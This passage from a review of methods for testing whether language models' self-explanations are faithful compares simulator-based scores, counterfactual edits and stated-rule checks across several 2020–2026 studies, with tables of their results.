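Mayne and colleagues object that this mainly tests whether the target model's beliefs match the simulator's. If the target model thinks that a dollar bill weighs 3 grams, a faithful explanation gets no credit, as in the question about pigs and chopsticks. The explanation can also get undeserved credit, as in the loan example. The target model might answer "yes" without comparing weights, only because it associates both objects with being light.

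A no-explanation baseline corrects only part of this problem. If the simulator knows both weights, it can answer "yes" without the explanation, so its correct guess doesn't add to the gain. But a faithful explanation still loses a point when the target model is wrong about dollar bills, and the baseline can't correct for that.

Mayne and colleagues' two-feature limit on counterfactual inputs reduces the problem. If only a patient's age changes, the simulator doesn't have to guess what the target model has learned about some new object. But if the explanation only identifies age as a factor, the simulator may still need outside knowledge to infer whether being older makes the diagnosis more likely.

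Chen and colleagues suggest that future tests let the simulator question the target model over several turns, which could reveal some of its beliefs.

Their instructions to simulators also include a case where outside knowledge and the explanation lead to different answers. The target model's explanation is that an elephant could not easily defeat a macaque, because an elephant weighs about 1 pound and a macaque about 20. The simulator must then predict how the model will answer when asked whether an elephant can defeat a tiger. General knowledge points to "yes", but the explanation points to "no", since a tiger weighs far more than a pound. If the simulator predicts "no" and the target model also answers "no", the simulator probably didn't succeed by using general knowledge. Such cases are better tests of whether the simulator learned from the explanation, but they are available only when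 the explanation contains an unusual claim.

### Would any sensible text help?

Any plausible explanation might improve a simulator's guesses, whoever wrote it. It could draw attention to relevant details or make the simulator more confident that the target model will repeat its original answer. Mayne and colleagues considered this objection to their results.

Without explanations, all five simulators in the study predicted too often that the target model would answer the counterfactual question differently. When the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 17.2%. With explanations, those figures fell to 20.4% and 11.8%. The researchers treat this as a real benefit, because the explanations corrected a bias in the simulators. But a text that only made the original answer sound well founded could have the same effect, even if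 it gave the wrong reasons.

To test this, they replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer. The simulator then predicted the same target model's answer to the same counterfactual question. The main comparison used three models from each family. It excluded simulators from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation, in case they favoured text from their own family.

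If self-explanations contain information that other models lack, they should produce a higher NSG, and their NSG was higher in all five families. The table gives NSG in percent, and its last column shows how much of the NSG remained after the swap.

| Target family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 | 91% |
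| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 | 92% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Without explanations, simulators predicted these Qwen models correctly about 72% of the time, so a three-point difference in NSG is less than one extra correct prediction per hundred. A model with no information about the target model except its answer could provide about nine-tenths of the gain.

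Mayne and colleagues focus on the remaining tenth. They argue that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, which means having information about it that an outside observer can't infer from their answers. Part of the advantage might come from models having access to their private reasoning before they explain themselves. That can't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models do no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though the smallest one.

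In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the counterfactual version, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted correctly when they had the target model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's. Since both explanations supported the same original answer, the simulators must have been using the content of the explanations.

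Nine-tenths of the gain survived the swap. On a sceptical reading, most of the gain comes from how any well-written text makes the simulator less likely to predict a changed answer, and the particular reasons in the text matter little. The drop in falsely predicted changes supports this. The negative scores on the Moral Machines dilemmas, where explanations from some models made simulators less accurate, also fit this reading, because a text that keeps the simulator predicting the original answer would lower its accuracy wherever the target model often changes its answer.

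The other reading is that the models share decision criteria. Different companies' models learn from similar material, and may weigh chest pain or blood pressure in much the same way when they assess a patient. Another model's explanation would then be partly faithful to the target model, especially when both gave the same answer, and that would be why it improves predictions.

The swap doesn't distinguish between these readings, but a tester could do so by asking the model that wrote the borrowed explanation the counterfactual question too. If the gain comes from shared criteria, borrowed explanations should help mostly when the two models give the same answer on the new case, and should mislead when their answers differ, as with the employee. If the gain is generic, agreement between the models should make little difference. Another control would be a fluent explanation that supports the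 same answer with irrelevant reasons.

Both readings weaken the case that self-explanations reveal much that is specific to the model. If models share criteria, the explanations may be largely faithful, but a developer could have learned most of the same things from a competitor's model. If the gain is generic, the explanations may not even be faithful. For the Qwen 3 models, only about 3 of the 34 points of NSG depend on the explanation coming from the target model itself, and the swap doesn't show where the other 31 come from.

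## Does the score change when the simulator changes?

The swap experiment kept the simulators and changed who wrote the explanation. A tester can also give the same explanation to different simulators. If the score depends only on the explanation and the target model, it should barely change. If it changes more than that, the methods should still rank in the same order. A tester who uses a single simulator can tolerate a shift in scores, but if the ranking changes, the choice of simulator affects how the methods compare.

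### Human simulators

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 study to isolate what explanations add to people's predictions. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then went back to the same examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the new inputs again. The researchers balanced right and wrong model answers, as *ConSim* later did, and compared five methods:

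- LIME listed the most influential features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a short rule that nearly guaranteed the same answer whenever it applied.
- Prototype showed the most similar case the model had stored.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that ended by flipping the answer.
- Composite combined the other four.

Only two results were clear. LIME helped on the income data, and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points (±8.6). The other estimates ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, with margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points. The study made twenty such comparisons, so chance could easily have produced one of the two clear results. All participants saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may account for some of the gains.

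The students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. Composite was among the best-rated methods, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the income data and 3.8 points on film reviews, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

These were small classifiers and older explanation methods. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, repeats the test with language models' self-explanations and gives people and models the same task. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. The human study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1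 acted as simulators on a larger set of questions.

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. One participant guessed that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. The researchers cite this as a case where a persuasive detail turned a correct guess into a wrong one.

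The language models seemed to benefit far more than people did. Across three target models, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by getting it to answer.

The effect is visible when GPT-4's chains of thought are the explanations and GPT-4 also wrote the follow-ups:

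| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions guessed, without explanation | 57% | 77% |
| Share of questions guessed, with explanation | 91% | 92% |
| Accuracy when it guessed, without | 84% | 86% |
| Accuracy when it guessed, with | 88% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy, without | 48% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy, with | 81% | 81% |

Both simulators end at the same accuracy, so the explanations look equally good by that measure. But GPT-3.5 Turbo gains 33 points and the other simulator gains 15, because GPT-3.5 Turbo declined more often at the start. If each had flipped a coin instead of declining, the gains would have been about 16 and 7 points. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the rule about declining, though GPT-3.5 Turbo would still have gained about twice as much.

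### The follow-up questions also matter

Three language models wrote sets of follow-up questions in the January study, and the researchers made the other four sets by editing the original questions. One type of edit changed an assumption. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace bowling pins, because the statuettes differ from pins in shape and weight and might get damaged. The follow-up asked whether Oscars modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight could replace them. A simulator that focuses on the shape and weight will predict "yes", while one that focuses on the damage may predict "no".

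The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4's explanations added for each simulator. The figures for the two models average the results for chains of thought and for explanations written after answering.

| Type of follow-up | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | −2 | 30 | 20 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 1 | 32 | 17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0 | 34 | 19 |
| Changes an assumption | 4 | 30 | 22 |
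| Replaces a key term | 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 2 | 28 | 22 |
| Adds background facts | 6 | 22 | 1 |

People gained most from explanations on questions with added background facts, while both models gained least on them. GPT-4.1 already predicted the answers to those questions well without an explanation, so it had little to gain. People made only 100 guesses for each question type, so the differences between types in their column amount to a handful of answers, and the order is uncertain. The drop from 22 points to 1 between the two models is much harder to attribute to chance.

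The stronger simulator did not match people's guesses more often overall, either. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same guess as the human participants 59% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 57% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. On questions with a changed assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 matched them 60% of the time. On questions with added facts, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched them 82% of the time and GPT-4.1 48%.

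The researchers also measured how often the language models repeated the target model's original answer. Both did this less often with explanations in nearly every comparison. The drop was largest, at 20 to 30 points, when GPT-4 had answered the original question wrongly and a language model had written the follow-up. The researchers see this as a helpful correction, but the simulator's task is to predict the target model, which may well repeat its mistake. A simulator that abandons the wrong answer may be solving the question itself rather than predicting the target's answer.

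### Two judges and a trained student

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words, mainly using GPT-5 mini as the simulator. They repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 for one target model, Llama 3 8B. They also used small "student" models, trained to imitate the target, as simulators. One student learned only from the target's answers and another from its answers and explanations, and the gain is the difference between them on new questions. The table gives the gains in exact matches, in percentage points.

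| Explanation of Llama 3's answer | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| That sentence and its key word | 8.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

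The six kinds of explanation rank in the same order with both judges, but the influential sentence helps one much more than the other. It adds about two-thirds as many points as the model's reasoning with GPT-5 mini, about a fifth as many with DeepSeek-R1, and none with the student. A randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points with GPT-5 mini, more than the influential sentence picked by the attribution method added with DeepSeek-R1.

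The judges also agreed much less on individual questions than on the order. They made the same prediction 29% of the time when they read the influential sentence and 53% of the time when they read the model's reasoning. Part of the disagreement came from how often each judge declared a question unanswerable. DeepSeek-R1 did this much more often than GPT-5 mini when it read the rewritten attributions.

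The judges' prompts may partly explain why the sentence helped GPT-5 mini so much. The target model answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, but the prompts printed in the paper give the judge only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence gives the judge part of the passage, which may contain the answer to the follow-up. The judge would then be using the explanation as a source of facts, whether or not it described what the target model relied on. The student, by contrast, read the passage at test time and gained nothing from training on such sentences.

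The student has a harder task than the judges, though, so it isn't a simple check on them. It has to learn from the explanations during training and apply them later without seeing them, while a judge reads one explanation and makes one guess. The order of the two explanation types also reversed with the student for another target model, Mistral 7B. Explanations written after the answer improved the student by 4.3 points, and reasoning written before the answer improved it by 3.3. GPT-5 mini had gained 2.8 points from the explanations and 18.4 from the reasoning.

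### Five simulators for the same 18 models

The headline NSG results are averages across five simulators. Mayne and colleagues report accuracy for each simulator, and the NSG column below is calculated from those accuracies. The last two columns show how often the simulator predicted that the target model's answer would change when it stayed the same. All figures are percentages.

| Simulator | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
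|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

As simulators, the three smaller open models gained 11 or 12 points from the explanations, and the two stronger proprietary models gained about 5 from the same explanations. The gap is narrower but remains when measured by NSG, with the open models gaining about a third of the possible improvement and the proprietary models less than a quarter. The comparison is not exact, because the published figures cover about 122,000 predictions for each open model and fewer than 20,000 for each proprietary one.

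Some of the difference may come from false changes, the simulator bias described earlier. Explanations roughly halved false changes for the open models, while the two proprietary models made fewer even without explanations, which left less to correct. Explanations therefore score higher when the simulator is weaker. In the January study, explanations had the opposite effect and made simulators less likely to expect the same answer again.

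Mayne and colleagues regard a general shift between simulators as harmless and ask whether the simulators rank the 18 target models alike. They measure this with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The five simulators score 0.75. For five rankings without ties, that is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.69 between pairs:

average rank correlation = (5 × 0.75 − 1) / (5 − 1) ≈ 0.69

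That is strong agreement, but two simulators can still order similar models differently. Averaging over more simulators makes the rankings more consistent. When the researchers compared every possible group of two simulators, W was 0.86, and for groups of four it was 0.95, although any two groups of four share three members and are bound to agree closely. Most changes in rank were among models in the middle of the list, whose scores did not differ significantly.

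A simulator may also predict better from explanations written by models in its own family. Gemma 3 27B seemed to do so, but the two OpenAI simulators did not, and Gemini 3 Flash did relatively poorly with Gemini explanations. The researchers judged these effects too small to threaten their main conclusion that explanations help on average. Explanations improved prediction in all but one of the 90 pairings of simulator and target model, the exception being GPT-5 mini predicting Qwen 3 0.6B. Changing the simulator therefore affects how much explanations help much more than whether they help.

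### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

Those results come from short descriptions of people and simple moral dilemmas. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour in longer, messier conversations, most of them with real users. Their system, CHIVE, looks for a surprising response, edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour then occurs.

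In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Each experiment produces a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They leave out the cases in between. A simulator reads the conversation and the claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true.

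The researchers trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using CHIVE's written findings as examples. They then gave the explanations to five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the explanations helped none of the simulators. After training, they helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest ones less accurate. A tester who used only one simulator could therefore have concluded either that the training worked or that it did harm, depending on the simulator.

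Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the trained models gave confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Such a prediction can lead a strong simulator to abandon a correct answer it would have reached from the conversation alone. A weak simulator is less affected because it would have reached fewer correct answers anyway. They add that a weak simulator may also fail to use a largely correct explanation, so neither kind of simulator gives a score that reflects only the explanation's quality.

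### When explanations make no difference

CHIVE's largest test of explanations found no benefit at all. Karvonen and colleagues gave simulators three tools for reading a target model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
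- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

A simulator could call its tool up to five times before estimating the probability that a claim was true. The table shows results on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The score is the chance that the simulator gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

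| Simulator | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three simulators. The researchers found the same with Opus 4.8 when they used Qwen3-8B as the target model, allowed more tool calls, or restored the claims that their quality checks had removed. Another model, Claude Fable 5, tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

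A null result like this could mean that the tools' output lacks the information needed to judge the claims, in which case a better simulator would not help. It could also mean that the output contains the information but the simulators fail to extract it, in which case the tools are better than their score suggests.

Some evidence suggests that the natural-language autoencoder's output lacks information the simulator needs. The researchers had Opus 4.8 search that output for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, it found such a statement for only three, or 0.6%. Searching the output for every position in the conversation, not just those the simulator had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%, so the simulator's choice of positions was not the main problem.

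Weaker hints were common. The output contained at least one hint of a causal link for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding this information to the predictions made from the conversation alone changed the score by only 0.001.

In other tests, these tools have also helped agents find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. The quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which an agent can spot. In CHIVE, the cause of a mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools may show both the name and the mistake without showing that the name caused the mistake.

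Other evidence suggests that the readers are the cause. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of those changes were to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved even though the tool had clearly influenced Opus 4.8's answers.

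Two examples from earlier runs show how this can happen. In the first, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that the recommendation would change if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The tool's output contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot. The simulator treated this as evidence against the claim, which was false.

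In the second case, Gemma turned a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about charity. Changing "crew" to "fans" removed the charity theme. The tool's output for the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the simulator wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter. In both cases, when the tool's output didn't mention a cause, the simulator treated that as evidence that there was no cause.

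Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are further evidence that the score depends on the simulator. Its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost less than 0.01. Each simulator chose which activations to inspect, so they did not all read the same text. Even so, whether a tester judged the tool harmful or merely useless would have depended on which simulator they used.

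The evidence for missing information is stronger, at least for the natural-language autoencoder, because searches of its output found very few causal statements. This evidence does not show whether the activations lack the information or the tool fails to extract it. The tool's descriptions may still be true, since a true description of an activation can be useless for predicting the effect of an edit. A tester could check the simulators separately by adding a correct causal statement to some of the tool's output. If their predictions improved, that would show that the simulators can use such information, and the original null result would be stronger evidence against the tool.

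## How is a prediction derived from an explanation that states a rule?

Direct prediction leaves the simulator out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain a claim precise enough to fix an answer.
2. Work out what the claim implies for a new input, by substitution, arithmetic or code.
3. Give the new input to the target model.
4. Compare the model's answer with the predicted one.

A rule is the simplest kind of claim an explanation can make. Other kinds include a set of numerical weights and a forecast of the answer. In the loan example, the threshold and the applicant's ratio are both given as numbers, so two testers will always derive the same prediction. In most cases, someone first has to turn the explanation into an exact claim and measure the input that the claim is about.

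### Deriving a new sentence from an explanation

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of the method in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. They objected to scores such as LAS, the leakage-adjusted measure, which rely on a separate model to read the explanations. Replacing that model could change the faithfulness score even if the explanation and the target model stayed the same.

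Their target model judged whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, followed from a photograph (entailment), conflicted with it (contradiction) or did neither (neutral). A second model, trained on human-written explanations, explained each label. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this arrangement.

The method rewrites the hypothesis using the explanation, then derives the label that the target model should give to the new sentence:

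| Original label | Hypothesis | Explanation | Rewritten hypothesis | Derived label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The dog is barking at the girl | The dog is an animal | The animal is barking at the girl | Entailment |
| Contradiction | An angry man grills vegetables | One cannot be happy and angry at once | A happy man grills vegetables | Entailment |
| Neutral | An old man sits alone because he lost his friends in a war | We cannot know that this is why he is alone | An old man sits alone | Entailment |
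| | | | An old man lost his friends in a war | Neutral |

For entailment, the derivation treats the explanation "a dog is an animal" as equating "dog" and "animal". If the photograph supports the sentence about the dog, it also supports the same sentence with "animal" in place of "dog". The swap works here, but it can fail in other sentences because not every animal is a dog. For example, "no dog is barking" doesn't imply "no animal is barking".

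When the label is contradiction, the explanation gives two terms that exclude each other. Swapping them doesn't necessarily make the sentence true, since the photograph might conflict with the sentence in other ways. Sia and colleagues therefore assume that the explanation is sufficient, meaning that it gives the whole reason for the label. If the man's mood is the only thing wrong with the sentence, correcting the mood changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

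When the label is neutral, the explanation separates what the photograph shows from what it leaves open. The model should label the first part as entailed and the second as neutral. In one of the researchers' handwritten examples, about a pole vaulter, the second part is identical to the original hypothesis, so that half of the test only checks whether the model repeats its answer.

The score is called Faithfulness-through-Counterfactuals, or FTC:

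FTC = 1 − distance between the target model's answer and the derived label

In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't, so the average FTC is the share of matches. Other versions use the model's probabilities, so a near miss gives a smaller distance than a confident wrong answer.

### How well the derivation worked

Simply substituting one term for another can produce nonsense. For the hypothesis "the boy is outside" and an explanation that tire swings are installed outside, it gives "the boy is a tire swing". The researchers therefore used GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small language model, to pick out the two terms and then rewrite the hypothesis. They first showed it 20 handwritten examples of each step.

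The score depended on the rewriter. With the same generated explanations and target model, 68% of answers matched the derived labels when GPT-Neo did the rewriting and 56% when fixed text patterns did it. The objection to external models therefore applies to this method too, although here the external model writes the test question instead of predicting the answer.

To validate FTC, Sia and colleagues asked people to label rewritten hypotheses, then checked whether FTC was higher where the target model agreed with their labels than where it disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, the versions of FTC scored between 0.58 and 0.75, and LAS scored between 0.41 and 0.59. The researchers expected FTC to do better because the check resembles how FTC is calculated.

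These figures leave out the cases where most annotators disagreed with the derived label. People's labels differed from the derived ones 47% of the time for contradictions, 13% for entailments, and 24% and 29% for the two neutral sentences. When the researchers put the excluded cases back, FTC on contradictions fell to between 0.44 and 0.47, no better than chance.

They blame poor explanations in the dataset. In one case, the hypothesis was "A dog is sitting on a porch" and the explanation was that a dog can't run and sit at the same time. The rewritten sentence, "A dog is running on a porch", still contradicted the photograph. If the photograph showed a dog running across a lawn, the explanation would be true and might even be what led a model to its answer, but it would not be the only reason for the contradiction. Because of the sufficiency assumption, the test counts a partial explanation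 as unfaithful.

A second check included explanations made deliberately bad by withholding some of the explanation generator's inputs. The target model's answers matched the derived labels 68% of the time when the generator received the photograph, the hypothesis and the label, compared with 65% when it received only the photograph, 62% with only the label and 59% with only the hypothesis. The full explanations therefore scored highest on FTC, whereas the label-only explanations scored above them on LAS.

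The gaps are small, though, given that some of these explanations came from a generator that had seen neither the photograph nor the hypothesis. Three of the four kinds of rewritten sentence should be entailed, so a target model that tends to answer "entailment" would match many derived labels regardless of the explanation.

### Rules that run as code

A more exact explanation leaves less room for errors when it is rewritten as code. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had GPT-4 learn an invented word such as "wudsy" from labelled text descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle". For each new set of objects, GPT-4 stated the rule it had inferred and then labelled the objects. GPT-3.5 drafted a Python version of each rule, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the code before comparing its output with GPT-4's labels.

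GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time when the true rule combined features with words such as "and", "or" and "not". On a sample of harder rules, such as "the only blue object", they agreed 95.5% of the time.

Many of the stated rules were wrong. For the 78 harder rules, GPT-4's final stated rule was never equivalent to the true one, and only 69% of its later labels were correct. But its stated rules predicted its labels, including the incorrect ones, which comparing its answers with the correct ones would not have shown.

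High agreement doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the rule before stating it, because it wrote the rule just before the labels and may have followed it like an instruction. Loo and colleagues take the agreement to mean that GPT-4 either used its stated rule or drew both the rule and the labels from a common internal representation.

### Stated thresholds for colour

The text descriptions stated exactly what each object was. Graded Color Attribution, a 2026 benchmark, applies the same kind of test to pictures. The researchers took 220 outline drawings of objects and coloured in between 0% and 100% of each one. They used the object's usual colour in one set, such as red for an apple, and an unusual colour in another, such as blue for a strawberry. A third set contained plain shapes, which have no usual colour.

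Five models and a group of people recruited online named the colours of drawings. They also stated the minimum share of an object's pixels that must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. This rule predicts the colour name exactly when the coloured share reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, for example, it predicts "red" for a drawing of an apple that is 70% red and "white" for one that is 50% red.

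The models' answers often contradicted their stated rules. For GPT-5 mini, this happened in nearly 60% of cases with familiar objects in their usual colours. Answers and rules agreed close to 100% of the time for drawings with no colour or full colour, where almost any threshold gives the same prediction, and least often when the coloured share was between 20% and 50%. The models tended to name the colour even when the coloured share was well below their threshold.

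The first three columns of figures show the average gap, in percentage points, between how often a model named the colour and how often its rule predicted that it would. The last column shows how much the stated threshold rose from an uncoloured to a fully coloured drawing, calculated from a straight-line fit for objects in their usual colours.

| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Plain shapes | Rise in stated threshold |
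|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 28 |

All five models departed furthest from their rules when objects had their usual colours. The researchers conclude that once a model recognises an object, what it has learned about the object's colour competes with the picture and the stated rule. Comparing usual with unusual colours gives better evidence for this than comparing objects with plain shapes, because the two colour sets use largely the same drawings. Plain shapes have fewer internal lines than the objects, which could make them easier to judge.

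The last column shows that every model gave higher thresholds for drawings with more colour. This is a separate problem, because a standing rule wouldn't depend on the picture. The drift disappeared when models gave their thresholds before seeing a picture. GPT-5's thresholds hardly drifted, but it still broke them often.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed its own rules most closely, but its thresholds still varied between prompts. When asked about the same apple, which was 10% red, in four kinds of prompt, it gave thresholds of 30%, 30%, 75% and 65%. It called the apple red in the first two cases and white in the others. In the second case, it broke its own rule by answering "red" even though it estimated that 15% to 25% of the apple was red and set its threshold at 30%.

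In the fourth case, the model estimated that 30% to 40% of the apple was red. If it had applied a 30% threshold to that estimate, answering "red" would have followed its rule. But a tester who applied the rule to the true figure of 10% would have recorded a violation.

The researchers therefore checked whether the models could judge the coloured share. When asked directly, GPT-5 mini and Opus 4.6 gave estimates close to the true percentages, while Haiku 4.5 and Qwen tended to overestimate. Poor vision could explain some of the violations by Haiku and Qwen, but it is a much less plausible explanation for those by GPT-5 mini. It can't be ruled out completely, because the check used a separate prompt and a model's estimate can vary between prompts, as it did for the apple.

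### Did people follow their own rules?

The researchers report that people, unlike the models, remained largely faithful to their thresholds. But people also did badly by the measure used for the models. Their answers near the 50% mark agreed with their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time. People who gave a threshold before labelling the drawings said 60% on average but started naming the colour at about 33%. Those who gave it afterwards said 52% but had started at about 26%. Someone who says 60% but starts at 33% breaks their own rule on every drawing that is 40%, 50% or 55% coloured.

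Agreement rose above 80% only when the researchers replaced the stated thresholds with ones fitted to people's own answers. A fitted threshold can show whether people label consistently, but not whether their explanations were faithful, because the calculation no longer uses the thresholds they stated.

The researchers didn't give the models this allowance and scored them against their stated thresholds throughout. They argued that the models weren't merely misjudging close cases, because the models named the colour even when the coloured share of the drawing was far below their thresholds. But people did that too. Fitted thresholds would probably have raised the models' scores as well, though perhaps by less. For every model except Opus 4.6, the chance of naming the colour rose gradually as more of the drawing was coloured, so no single threshold would fit its answers closely.

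Another difference favoured the models. They stated a new threshold with each drawing, while each person stated one for the whole survey.

The researchers' defence of the human results is that people overestimate coloured areas. If a drawing that is 33% coloured looks 60% coloured, a person who names the colour is following a 60% rule. Other research supports part of this explanation:

- The research they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%, which is too small to account for a gap of about 26 percentage points.
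- In *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy*, most of the 238 participants overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones. The error for small proportions is in the right direction.
- In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, 40 radiologists estimated how much of a lung was coloured red. Their average error was about 1 percentage point on simple images, but they overestimated by about 10 points on images designed to mislead them.
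- The researchers also cite Warden, Witt and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size*. That study is about how varied a set of colours or sizes looks, which is a different question from how much of an area is coloured.

The survey recorded people's colour choices, certainty and thresholds, but not their estimates of the coloured share. It therefore can't show whether people followed their stated rules but misjudged the coloured share, or stated rules about twice as strict as the ones they used. Both may have happened. The stated and fitted thresholds were both lower in the group that answered the threshold question last. This suggests that the two thresholds are related, but it is consistent with either possibility.

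### The input as the respondent perceives it

To apply a rule correctly, a tester needs to know what the target model perceived, but usually knows only the true value. Suppose the model's rule is to answer "red" when a drawing is more than 50% red, and "white" otherwise. If a drawing is 45% red but the model sees it as 58% red, the tester predicts "white" and the model answers "red". The tester then records a violation, even though the model followed its rule. An error of perception can also make a false rule look accurate. Removing the simulator doesn't solve this problem, because the target model makes the error.

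The same problem arises with text when a rule depends on how the model classifies a request. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request. A judge model sorted the rules into types, and a fixed procedure then derived whether the target model should refuse each request.

DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would refuse all requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It broke its rule if it classified the request as proselytising, but it may have classified it as ordinary religious writing, to which the rule didn't apply. Mittal checked by hand that the requests were for proselytising, but this doesn't show how the model classified them.

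Average agreement between stated rules and behaviour ranged from 25% for Llama 3.3 70B to 80% for o4-mini. However, o4-mini gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories, often because it declined to describe its policy. Its test therefore had lower coverage (the share of inputs for which the explanations imply a definite prediction). Counting the missing rules as failures reduces its score to 57%, close to GPT-4.1's 55%.

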